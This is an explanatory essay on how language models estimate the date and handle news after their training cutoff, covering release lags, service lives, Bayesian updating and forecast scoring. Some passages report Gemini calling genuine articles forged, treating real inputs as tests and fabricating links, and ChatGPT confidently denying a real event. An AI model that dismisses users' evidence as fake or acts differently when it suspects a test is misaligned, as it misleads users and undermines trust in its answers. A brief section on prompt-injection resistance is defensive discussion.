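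A more reliable method is to train a model only on older text. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this with a series of models, each with a different cutoff year. The 2020 model's perplexity rose steadily on text from after its cutoff, as it should if the model had never seen any. But this method requires training a new model for every date.

### Clocks, timestamps and search

A product can also give the model a tool that returns the current date and time, as a reply in the Cursor thread suggests. The result is correct whenever the model calls the tool, even three weeks into a conversation. But a model that already assumes it is 2024 may not call it, so the tool works best alongside an injected date.

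Timestamps on every message give the model the time without it having to ask. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents negotiating a job offer within four to six minutes. Agents that were also told the time remaining at every turn often did substantially better than those told only the total time at the start. When the limit was a number of turns, which the agents could count for themselves, they closed nearly every deal.

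Even with timestamps, a model has to judge how much a gap in time matters. A share price needs checking again after a few minutes, while a published regulation may not need it after a month. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which an assistant has looked something up and the user later asks a follow-up question. The assistant can answer from the earlier result or look it up again. They gave each of 1,864 conversations three different gaps before the last question and had at least five people judge what the assistant should do.

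The score is the average of two rates:

score = ½ × (share of cases needing a new lookup where the model did one + share of the other cases where it didn't).

A model scores 50% if it always looks things up again or if it never does. The models tested scored close to 50% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. These were the clearer cases, because the researchers had already removed the 46% on which people were unsure or disagreed. Prompt instructions helped most models only a little, while further training on examples of this kind worked better. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds elapsed time into the model as a number through a separate channel, so it never appears in the text.

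Search is the only one of these methods that can supply an event's outcome as well as the date. Google recommends turning it on whenever a model may need recent facts. Search works poorly as a replacement for date injection, because the model needs the date to write a good query and to tell whether the pages it finds are old. With gpt-5.6-luna, the search tool introduced the wrong date.

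## How should a model estimate the date when nobody tells it?

A model that receives no date can still estimate one, because developers release and retire models on fairly regular schedules. The present date N is the sum of three quantities,

N = C + L + T,

where C is the knowledge cutoff, L is the lag from the cutoff to release, and T is how long the model has been in service when the conversation takes place. A model may know C roughly. It has to estimate L and T from what happened to earlier models, and it can then adjust the total using clues in the conversation.

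### Release lags

Recent lags between training cutoff and release range from two months to fifteen. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for a model that came out more than ten months later. The lag for GPT-5.6 Sol was about five months, based on the cutoff in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* and a release date from Box, a file-storage company that offers the model to its customers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the longest lag. Its cutoff was January 2025, according to a Google guide reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026), and Google released the stable version on 7 May 2026.

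The other dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and the Fable and GPT-6 pages used in earlier sections. Where a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the lag starts at the end of that month. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the table gives the release and retirement dates on Amazon's cloud service.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Lag | Retirement | Service life |
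|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 Sep 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | 10 months | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jul 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 2 months | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Jan 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 10 months | 26 Mar 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Jan 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 15 months | None announced | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | 4 months | 9 Jun 2027 or later | At least 12 months |
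| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 Feb 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 5 months | None announced | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Jun 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | 2 months | 1 Sep 2027 or later | At least 12 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 Apr 2026 | 8 Sep 2026 | 4 months | 8 Sep 2027 or later | At least 12 months |

The median lag is about four and a half months, and the two Gemini models and GPT-5 raise the mean to six and a half. Models with the same cutoff can have different lags. Anthropic gives a June 2026 cutoff for both Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic (2026) lists Haiku 5.5 as an October release, at least a month after Fable 5.1.

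The lag also depends on the choice of cutoff. Sonnet 4.5's lag is two months counted from July 2025, when its training data end, but eight months counted from January 2025, the end of the period that Anthropic considers reliable. A model should therefore add a longer lag if it estimates its cutoff from the period its training data cover well than if it starts from the date its data end.

### Service lives

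Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. A deprecated model keeps running for at least 60 days after the announcement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists API retirement dates for eleven Claude versions whose names include dates from February 2024 to September 2025. The retirement dates fall 12 to 25 months after the dates in the names, with an average of 15.7 months. Google kept its stable Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 models available for 12 to 16 months.

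Some models last much longer. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, 29 months after the date in its name and more than three years after its stated cutoff of October 2023.

A company can also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after the date in its version name. It is due to remain in the API until 1 April 2027. Estimating the date is also most useful in the API, because developers who build on it often forget to supply the date.

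Open-weight models have no retirement date, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. For example, Van Adrichem and colleagues published tests of Pythia in August 2026, almost six years after its training data ends.

### Time in service at a random moment

Suppose the release lag is five months and the service life D is equally likely to be 12 or 24 months. Conversations then take place an average of 15 months after the cutoff. Adding half the 18-month average service life to the release lag gives 5 + 9 = 14 months, which is too low.

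The extra month comes from the fact that a model with a longer life has more conversations. Take one model that serves for 12 months and another that serves for 24, with equally many conversations every month. Two thirds of all their conversations are with the longer-lived model. Its average conversation takes place 12 months after release, compared with 6 for the shorter-lived one, so the overall average is

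⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 12 = 10 months.

The same argument works for any mix of service lives. Write E[D] for the average life and E[D²] for the average of its square. A random conversation is with a model of life d with probability d × P(D = d) ÷ E[D], and on average it comes d ÷ 2 months after release. Multiplying these and adding up over all possible lives gives

E[T] = E[D²] ÷ (2E[D]).

In the example, E[D²] is (144 + 576) ÷ 2 = 360, and 360 ÷ 36 = 10. An equivalent formula is E[D] ÷ 2 + Var(D) ÷ (2E[D]), where Var(D) is the variance of the service life. The second term is the extra month, and it is zero only if every model has the same service life. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Someone who arrives at a bus stop at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so on average they wait longer than half the average gap.

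For the eleven Claude versions, the formula gives 8.4 months, compared with 7.9 months for half the average lifetime. The difference is small because most versions lasted between 12 and 17 months. Adding a five-month lag puts the estimate for a Claude model a little over 13 months after the cutoff.

All of this assumes that people use a model equally heavily throughout its life. If use instead fell in a straight line from release to zero at retirement, the average conversation in the 12-or-24 example would come 6.7 months after release, or 11.7 months after the cutoff. If use rose in a straight line from zero at release, the average conversation would come 13.3 months after release, or 18.3 months after the cutoff.

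A model's use in chat apps probably falls over time. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI gave no such figure for its API. Use there may fall less, because a company that has tested its product with one version has a reason to keep that version until it is shut down. For models that don't receive the date, constant use over time seems a reasonable starting assumption, though nobody has published the data to check it.

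Conversations also spread widely around the average date. In the example, four out of five take place between about 7 and 25 months after the cutoff. Suppose the model's cutoff is 31 December 2025, so that it comes out on 31 May 2026. Each of its first 12 months in service then accounts for 1/18 of the conversations, and each of the next 12 for 1/36, because the model has only an even chance of still running then. Adding up the months gives a 39% chance that the present year is 2026, 47% for 2027, 14% for 2028 and zero for 2025. The average date is the end of March 2027.

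### Correcting a cutoff guessed too early

If nobody has told the model its cutoff either, its guess at C will usually be too early. Let b be the size of this error. The estimate becomes

N = guessed cutoff + b + L + T.

Two sources give rough estimates of b. Among the five models in the table from LLMLagBench, the median model put its cutoff about nine months before the date its developer gave. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the years implied by 13 base models' use of tense. These were too early for eight models, correct for four and too late for one, or about eight months too early on average. If the example model guesses that its cutoff is April 2025, adding eight months gives the correct cutoff, December 2025. Adding another 15 months gives a best estimate of March 2027 for the current date, almost two years after the cutoff it guessed.

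The correction should differ between models, and a developer could measure it before release. When the prompt included a month, the dates implied by the base models' use of tense were only about three months early on average, excluding one outlier. No standard correction would fix an answer as far off as GPT-OSS-120B's September 2021. A model that has been told its cutoff should not add b.

### Clues in the conversation

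Researchers were using clues in text to work out dates long before chatbots. In 2012, Nathanael Chambers of the US Naval Academy built a system that used time expressions to estimate when an undated document was written. For example, a document that contains "since 1999" must have been written in 1999 or later. Using such expressions improved on earlier models by 77%.

A language model can use dates in files to estimate the current date. If a user pastes in a server log whose last entry is from 12 February 2027, the present is almost certainly that day or later. It is probably not much later, because people usually ask for help with recent logs. A log that ends in 2019 hardly changes the estimate, since people keep old files for years. The model also has to consider what each date refers to, because a lease may list an expiry date in 2031 and a programmer may fill a test file with arbitrary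 dates.

Software versions can be just as informative. OpenAI recommends that developers replace GPT-5 with gpt-6.1-sol before it shuts GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026, and some of them will presumably ask GPT-5 to help with the change. GPT-5's training text predates GPT-5 itself, so a name that implies a later generation of models is strong evidence that a good deal of time has passed since its training.

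An unfamiliar product name is weaker evidence, because it may be obscure or misspelt rather than new. A user's "Happy New Year" narrows down the month but not the year, while a mention of "the men's World Cup last summer" could put the conversation between autumn 2026 and early summer 2027.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. For each possible year, multiply its probability before the clue by the chance of seeing that clue in that year, then divide by the sum of these products:

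P(year given clue) = P(year) × P(clue given year) ÷ sum over all years.

Suppose an accounting program gets a new version every year, and the newest one in the example model's training text is version 7, from 2025. A user asks about version 9. The model might guess that 2% of questions about the program would mention version 9 in 2026, mostly because of typing errors, 20% in 2027, and 50% in 2028.

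| Year | Before the clue | Chance of the clue | Product | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 39% | 2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 2027 | 47% | 20% | 9.4% | 55% |
| 2028 | 14% | 50% | 6.9% | 40% |

The best guess is still 2027, but 2028 has become almost three times as likely, and 2026 is nearly ruled out. The percentages for the clue are invented, and a real model's would be rough too, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the chance of seeing the clue in 2026 were 5% instead of 2%, the probability of 2026 would still be only about 11%.

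The model could get the update wrong by counting the same evidence twice, for example by treating version 9 and a file format introduced with version 9 as separate clues. It could also dismiss the clue as an error or as fiction, as Gemini did with the log from 2026, and then no amount of evidence would change its estimate.

### What to answer when someone asks the year

The example model could answer "What year is it?" in at least three ways. It could reply "It's 2025", giving the year its data end, as the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models did. It could reply that it has no way of knowing. Or it could reply "It's probably 2027, but I can't see a date. My training data end in late 2025, and people often use models for a year or two after that."

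The first answer, the cutoff year, is wrong in every conversation after the example model's release. It does better for a model released in the same year as its cutoff. Fable 5.1 would be right to say "2026" until the end of December, but that period would include only 22% of its conversations if its service life were also 12 or 24 months. The cutoff year is a good indication of how recent the model's information is, and the model should present it as that rather than as the current year.

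Saying "I don't know" is accurate but usually unhelpful, because the model can narrow the date down considerably. That answer makes sense when a wrong date could do harm and the right one is easy to get. A will or a medication schedule needs the exact day, so an estimate with a two-year range doesn't help. Even then, the model should go on to ask for the date, or check a clock if it has one. If it is filling in a form with nobody to ask, it can leave the date blank and point this out.

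In most other cases the best guess is more useful. It will be wrong about half the time in this example, so the model has to mention the uncertainty, in one short sentence. If the user then says "I know you can't be sure, just give me a year", the model should say 2027 without repeating the caveat.

A model's estimate of the date matters more when it is a hidden step in answering another question, because the user never thinks to check it. Few people need a chatbot to tell them the year, since their device almost certainly shows the date.

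### Ages, deadlines and "the latest" product

Ages are a simple case. Someone born on 14 June 1990 was 35 at the example model's cutoff. At a random moment when the model is in use, that person has a 65% chance of being 36, a 32% chance of being 37, and a 3% chance of still being 35. A good answer says "36 or 37", which is almost always right, and gives the birth date so the user can work out the exact age.

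Deadlines need more care because overestimating the time left can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a user asks for help with a grant application that closes on 31 January 2027. About 56% of the example model's conversations take place after that date, so the model can't safely say whether the deadline has passed. It should mention the closing date early in its answer and ask the user to check it. If it has to plan without knowing, it should assume that little time is left, since a user who wrongly believes there are months to spare may lose the grant, while hurrying unnecessarily only takes up an evening.

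The more often new versions of a product appear, the sooner a model's knowledge of "the latest" one goes out of date. If a company releases a phone every September, there is a 78% chance that the newest one the example model knows of already has a successor. The model should call it "the latest I know of, from September 2025" and add that a newer one has probably come out.

AI models go out of date faster than phones. OpenAI's page for GPT-5, written when GPT-5.1 was new, recommends "the latest GPT-5.1", but OpenAI now recommends that developers replace GPT-5.1 with GPT-6 Sol. A coding assistant can break a program by writing in the name of the newest model it knows. If its training data end in mid-2025, that name could well be Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired on 15 June 2026. Any program that still requests Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's API gets an error. An assistant that estimates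 that more than a year has passed since its cutoff therefore has good reason to look up the current list of models before writing the name.

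## What should a model do when told of events after its cutoff?

Users often know about events that a model's training text doesn't cover. The day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the date was 17 November 2025 and couldn't convince it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that he gave it news articles, images and search results. Gemini accused him of faking them with AI and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. By Karpathy's account, it also argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated.

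Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, it returned articles reporting the same events as the ones Gemini had rejected, and Gemini accepted the date and apologised. Because a pasted article is easy to forge, Gemini would have been justified in replying "I can't check this", but not in calling the pasted articles fake.

Karpathy thought he might have been using an early version of Gemini 3 with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model was partly following its instructions, so the case is weaker evidence about the model itself.

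### Real news treated as fiction

Gemini's disbelief didn't always show in its answers. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that she had Gemini 3 help edit her writing. Its suggestions contained no hint of disbelief, but the summary of its reasoning that Google displays showed that it had treated her nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario". It also took the date in the system prompt, 18 November 2025, to be in the future, and GPT-5, released that August, to be an invented model.

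Three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, by jefftk, reported the same pattern with search turned on. Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had flagged the search results as suspicious because they had 2026 dates and mentioned JD Vance as vice president, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me". For another question, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated". Gemini treated the correct date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that somebody was testing it.

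jefftk writes that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of extra time and text on the puzzle. But disbelief may also spoil the result. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes having Gemini convert a website to a new format. The model offered to add links supporting some statements about a war, and every link led to an error page. It then explained why it took 2026 to be the future. Models also invent links when they have the date right, so the two faults may be unrelated.

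Google's earlier models had the same problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum thread from April 2025, users complain that the model treats 2025 as the future or anything newer than its training data as a typo. It is less clear whether the newest models still do this. The press doesn't seem to have reported a similar case involving Gemini 4, but those models are only a few months old, and users rarely complain about errors that appear only in a model's reasoning.

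### The morning of 3 January 2026

ChatGPT has made the same kind of error. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* describes how, a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED asked the free default versions of several chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader.

Asked about the US invasion of Venezuela and capture of Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* adds that ChatGPT blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search product, also denied the capture, while Google's chatbot got it right. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) reports that Claude first said this hadn't happened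 as of its January 2025 cutoff. Claude then searched the web and summarised the morning's events from ten news sources.

WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead blames the software that decides when to search. Two days after the raid, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead it to use less computation on an answer.

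CJR is right that an old cutoff can't fully explain the wrong answer, but neither can ChatGPT's failure to search. Without searching, ChatGPT could still have replied that it had no information from after September 2024, the cutoff of the version WIRED used. Its second mistake was to claim that an event hadn't happened because it had no record of it. Better decisions about when to search would prevent the first mistake, but a model with no search tool could still make the second.

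### Why would a model doubt real news?

The training text may be part of the explanation. A model whose text ends in January 2025 has never read a genuine report from 2026. Any page it saw with a 2026 date was a forecast, a story, an invented example or a mistake. The rule that such pages aren't real news was therefore correct throughout training and became false only when people were still using the model in 2026. This is an inference from how training works, and it would apply to every language model. The difference between the two Google models in *HALLMARK* suggests that post-training probably matters too.

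Training models to resist manipulation might make them more suspicious of reports of events after their cutoff. One reader of jefftk's post wondered whether Gemini's disbelief was a side effect of training it to resist prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives instructions in quoted text and search results no authority by default. Such a rule covers only instructions, but a model that learns it might also start to doubt what those sources report.

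This explanation is conjecture, and it fits only some of the cases. It could account for jefftk's examples, because search results are an obvious place to inject instructions. But Karpathy's Gemini rejected articles from the user and accepted the ones it found on the web.

Blair suspects that Gemini 3 was trained too much on artificial scenarios. Developers invent many tasks for reinforcement learning, and a model trained on them may come to treat any unusual input as another test. When Blair gave Gemini a casual coding task and asked how likely it was to be an evaluation, its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. jefftk's examples fit this explanation well, since the model's reasoning in them repeatedly mentions tests and simulations.

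Blair also found that Gemini could reproduce the "canary string" from BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions. Test authors put such a string in their files so that developers can find them and keep them out of training data. But the string also appears in ordinary web pages about these tests, so Gemini could have learned it without seeing the questions. Blair's explanation is also conjecture, and only Google could check it properly, by training versions of the model with fewer artificial scenarios.

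Whatever its origin, the suspicion of being in a test is hard to remove with evidence. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) ÷ P(evidence if a test).

A careful tester would supply a consistent date and matching articles, so the model is about as likely to see them in a test as in reality. Seeing them therefore hardly changes the odds that it is being tested. But the model usually doesn't need to know whether it is. If the conversation is a test, the tester most likely wants the answer that would be right in a real one, so the model loses little by treating the date and the news as real.

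### When a missing record counts as evidence

A missing record counts against an event only if the model would probably know about the event had it happened. If d is again the probability of that, the missing record multiplies the odds that the event happened by

P(no record if it happened) ÷ P(no record if it didn't) = 1 − d.

If there is a 95% chance that the training data would mention an event had it happened, finding no mention divides the odds that it happened by 20. For an event after the cutoff, that chance is zero, so the missing record is no evidence that the event didn't happen.

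A user's claim also changes the odds. The minister in the earlier example has a 10% chance of leaving office in any three-month period. Suppose users are 20 times as likely to mention the departure if it happened as if it didn't. The table gives the probability that the minister left, for a model with no record of it.

| When the minister is supposed to have left | d | Before the user's claim | After the user's claim |
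|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the cutoff | 95% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Last three months before the cutoff | 30% | 7% | 61% |
| After the cutoff | 0% | 10% | 69% |

The inputs are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. In the first row, the model can fairly reply that it has no record of the departure and would expect to have one. In the last row, the only reason to doubt the departure is that ministers don't often leave.

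That reason is much stronger for a dramatic event. Hardly anyone asks why the US captured a president it hasn't captured, so the question WIRED asked would be far more than 20 times as common after a real capture. Suppose the chance of a foreign power capturing a particular president in a given period is 1 in 1,000. The same factor of 20 would raise this to only 2%, which might make ChatGPT's denial look sensible, but a factor of 100,000 would raise it to 99%.

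False rumours make such confidence unsafe, because they prompt the same question. Suppose the chance of a convincing false report of a capture is 1 in 500, and that it leads to as many questions as a real capture would. Then the probability of a real capture, given that someone asks about one, would be only 33%. If false reports led to a tenth as many questions, it would be 83%. A model can't tell from the conversation alone which figure is closer to the truth.

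Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, including claims about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple chatbots repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its articles on the claims. A model trained simply to believe users about recent events would probably make more of these errors.

### The rules developers give their models

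Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same main rule as the Fable 5.1 prompt, that the model should answer like a well-informed person from its cutoff month. Similarly, someone who comes home after six months at a polar research station and hears about a new prime minister neither accuses their friends of inventing one nor pretends to have known already.

Both prompts also tell the model not to confirm or deny later events that it can't check. Anthropic's earlier prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 gave the lack of a search tool as the reason and told the model to say explicitly that it often can't know either way.

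A model following this rule is more reserved than the person back from the polar station, who would normally take a friend's word for the news. The model can still accept a claim for the purposes of the task. If a user says that the prime minister has changed and wants help with a letter, the model can address it to the new one. A model that answered every mention of recent news with "I can't confirm that" would be following the rule too literally and would quickly become tiresome. The rule also depends on the prompt giving the right cutoff, and dmarkin found that GPT-5.4's prompt didn't.

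OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives more general guidance. It lists outdated information as one source of uncertainty and suggests the phrase "If my information is up to date". It ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro was confident and wrong, so "I don't know" would have ranked two places higher.

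One example in the Model Spec is about the population of Paraguay. The good answer uses a web search and gives about 6.97 million as of 8 January 2025. The bad answer gives the 2022 census figure, 6.11 million, as the current population. The census figure would have been acceptable with its date and without the word "currently".

The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy could also encourage disbelief if a model applied it too broadly. The rule tells the model not to change its stance "solely to agree with the user". A user who keeps insisting that US forces have captured Maduro can seem to be pushing a false claim, but the user is also providing evidence about a period that the model's training text doesn't cover. Taking that evidence into account isn't sycophancy.

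OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The difference between false and unsupported matters for post-cutoff events. If a user says that Germany won the 2018 men's football World Cup, it makes sense for the model to correct them, because its training data contradicts the claim. If the user says that a government fell last week, a correction doesn't make sense, because the claim is only unsupported.

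### The Opus 5 notice

Anthropic also writes specific facts into prompts when it doesn't want to rely on the general rule, as it did with the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Users were likely to ask about the suspension because it ended about three weeks before Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026.

The notice links to Anthropic's statement and says that it is the model's only source on these events. It also tells the model not to deny that the suspension happened. Willison reads the notice as a way to prevent wrong answers. If the general rule always worked, a model without the notice would at worst say that it couldn't verify the suspension. So Anthropic may have expected, or already seen, some outright denials, though it doesn't say so.

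A notice like this can settle the question, because the model can treat the developer's account of its own products as reliable. The notice was still in the prompt on 9 November, and its dates show that the events are months old. But another passage describes the confusion users may have when software redirects their questions from a Fable model to Opus 5, and calls the situation "very recent". The 30 October version of the prompt contains the same words. Because the passage has no date, the model can't tell when those words stop being true.

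### A reported death

Suppose a user writes that a famous 85-year-old actor died last week and asks for a short tribute. The claim is plausible, since about one in ten men of that age die within a year. But false reports of celebrity deaths are common, so a model with a search tool should check first.

If a user says an actor has died and asks for a tribute, a model without a search tool can write it from what it knows of the actor's life. It should say that it has no information about the death and that the user should check the report before publishing the tribute. This follows Anthropic's rule and still gives the user what they asked for. Denying the death would be worse, especially if the user knew the actor personally.

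If a user says that their father has died, the model has no way to check. The deaths of most private people never appear in a model's training text, even when they happened ten years before the cutoff. The lack of a record therefore gives the model no reason to doubt the user, and asking for proof would be hurtful.

### A new president

Portugal's election is an easier case. Suppose that in August 2026 someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help with a letter to President Seguro. The model knows from its training text that Seguro led the first round, which is consistent with his now being president. It can reply, "I know he reached the run-off but not who won, so I'll go by what you say", and then write the letter. It also has to treat Seguro as president in everything it writes afterwards. If the letter mentioned Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa as the current president, it would be outdated even though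 the model had accepted the news.

An unexpected change is harder for a model to accept. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes a long argument in which ChatGPT finally accepted that Sanae Takaichi had become Japan's prime minister, but not that Maduro had fallen. When the blogger asked Claude about this, it suggested that ChatGPT might have had more training data about one event than the other, but this is a guess because Claude has no access to that data.

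The second claim also seems less likely beforehand, because Japan changes its prime minister often, while foreign troops very rarely capture a president. If both events came after ChatGPT's cutoff, its lack of a record was no evidence against either. ChatGPT had good reason to treat the second claim as less likely, but not to keep denying it once the user had repeated it and offered details that the model couldn't check.

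### A false rumour

Suppose a user asks for a social media post about a quarrel between two members of a royal family, and the quarrel never happened. A model without search can't tell this request from one about a real quarrel. It should neither confirm nor deny the story, and it also shouldn't write a post that presents the quarrel as fact. Such a post would help to spread the rumour even if the model first told the user "I can't verify this".

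The model has to consider what happens if the claim is false. The user would have to correct the letter to President Seguro, but thousands of people might read something untrue about two named people in the post. The model can offer to write the post once the user has a reliable source, or write a version that clearly attributes the claim to whoever made it.

A model can safely reject some claims about recent events without a search. If a user says that last month a company started selling an engine that runs forever without fuel, the model can answer from physics, which hasn't changed since its cutoff. If the user says that somebody who died in 1997 gave an interview last week, the model can point out the death. Anthropic's rule allows this because it covers only claims that the model can't verify without search, so a model that refused to comment on anything after its cutoff would be applying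 the rule too broadly.

### Search results that conflict

Search results may seem to disagree about whether an event happened, but many of these conflicts disappear when the model compares dates. On the morning of 3 January, most pages about Maduro still described him as Venezuela's president, while a few new ones reported his capture. The older pages were correct when they were written, but a model that went with the majority would have rejected the news. Models should therefore give more weight to reliable pages written after the supposed event.

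Other conflicts disappear when the model checks what each page is about. *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026) examined the claim that images online showed Maduro's arrest, and rated it "False" because the images were AI-generated or manipulated. A model that read only the claim and the verdict could conclude that the arrest never happened. But the same article states that US forces captured Maduro and that he was in a New York jail. Fake pictures of an event are poor evidence that it didn't happen, since a real event on that scale also gives people a reason to make them.

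The source of a page matters too. One of the results Gemini flagged in jefftk's test came from SpaceForce.mil. Only the US military can register addresses ending in .mil, so this was some of the best evidence the model could have found that the results were real. Ten websites repeating one anonymous post count as a single source.

Sometimes the conflict is real, as when two reliable news agencies give different accounts within the same hour. The model should then report both accounts, with the time of each, and say where they agree. If both agencies report that soldiers entered the presidential palace but only one reports an arrest, the model can state as fact that soldiers entered and attribute the report of an arrest to the agency that made it.

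## What should a model say about an outcome still pending?

A model can be unsure whether an outcome is final yet, and separately unsure what the outcome is or will be. "Candidate A may have won" mixes the two, so the user can't tell whether the vote is over. If it is, they can search for the result, but if not, they can only wait or ask for a forecast.

### A vote that has probably happened

Suppose a model has no search tool and hasn't been told the date. It estimates an 80% chance that a vote has taken place, perhaps by estimating the date from release schedules, and a 70% chance that candidate A wins, perhaps based on polls in its training text. The earlier example model, released on 31 May 2026, would give about 80% for a vote due in mid-September 2026.

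If the timing of the vote has no bearing on who wins, multiplying the chances gives four possibilities:

| | A wins | A loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote has taken place | 56% | 24% | 80% |
| Vote is still to come | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

"A won" is true in only one of these four cases, so it has a 56% chance of being right. There is another 14% chance that A wins later, in which case the answer names the right person but is still premature closure, like ChatGPT's answer about Labour in 2024. The timing can also depend on who is ahead, for instance if a government postpones a vote it expects to lose. If we don't assume that the timing and the result are unrelated, the chance that A has already won could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

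A model asked about a vote whose result it doesn't have should say when the vote was due, who was ahead, and whether the result is likely to be available by now. Saying only "I cannot know" is accurate about the result but leaves out almost everything useful. A better answer would be: "The vote was due in September 2026, so it has probably taken place, but I don't have the result. In December 2025, when my information ends, A was the favourite, with about a 70% chance of winning."

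Keeping the two estimates separate also makes the answer easy to correct. If the user replies that it is 1 August 2026, the 80% chance that the vote has happened falls to almost zero, but the 70% chance that A wins doesn't change. If the user says the vote was last week, the 80% becomes 100%, and the model can say that A probably won. News that A's main rival has withdrawn would change only the 70%.

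### How to score a forecast

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how deeply respected analysts disagreed with one another about the cold war. A record of past forecasts can settle which analysts to believe where credentials couldn't, as long as the forecasts contain probabilities.

One vote can't show whether a forecast of 70% was any good, but a few hundred forecasts can. A forecaster has good calibration if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, about 20% of those they give a 20% chance, and so on. Expected calibration error measures how far a forecaster is from this. It sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, finds the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened in each group, and averages the gaps:

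calibration error = sum over groups of (forecasts in group ÷ all forecasts) × | average forecast − share that happened |.

The Brier score takes (p − o)² for each forecast and averages the results, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Take a forecaster with ten yes-or-no questions, five of which come out "yes":

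| Forecast | Questions | Came out "yes" | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0.10 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0.10 | 1 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3² = 0.85 |

The calibration error is 0.10 and the Brier score is 1.70 ÷ 10 = 0.17. Someone who answered 50% to all ten questions would have a calibration error of zero, because half the events happened, but a worse Brier score of 0.25. A good forecaster therefore has to be well calibrated and also tell likely events from unlikely ones.

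The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate or to hedge. If the real chance of an event is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. With a 70% chance that A wins, forecasting 100% has an expected score of 0.30, forecasting 50% has 0.25, and forecasting 70% has 0.21. By this measure, certainty about A's victory is even worse than a shrug.

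### Forecasting from memory

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. The models received each question and the rules for settling it, and had to rely on what they already knew. The answer to 40% of the questions was "yes", so giving every question a 40% chance of "yes" would have earned a Brier score of 0.24, the "base rate" that a useful forecaster should beat.

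Nel reports calibration errors from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2. Only Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227.

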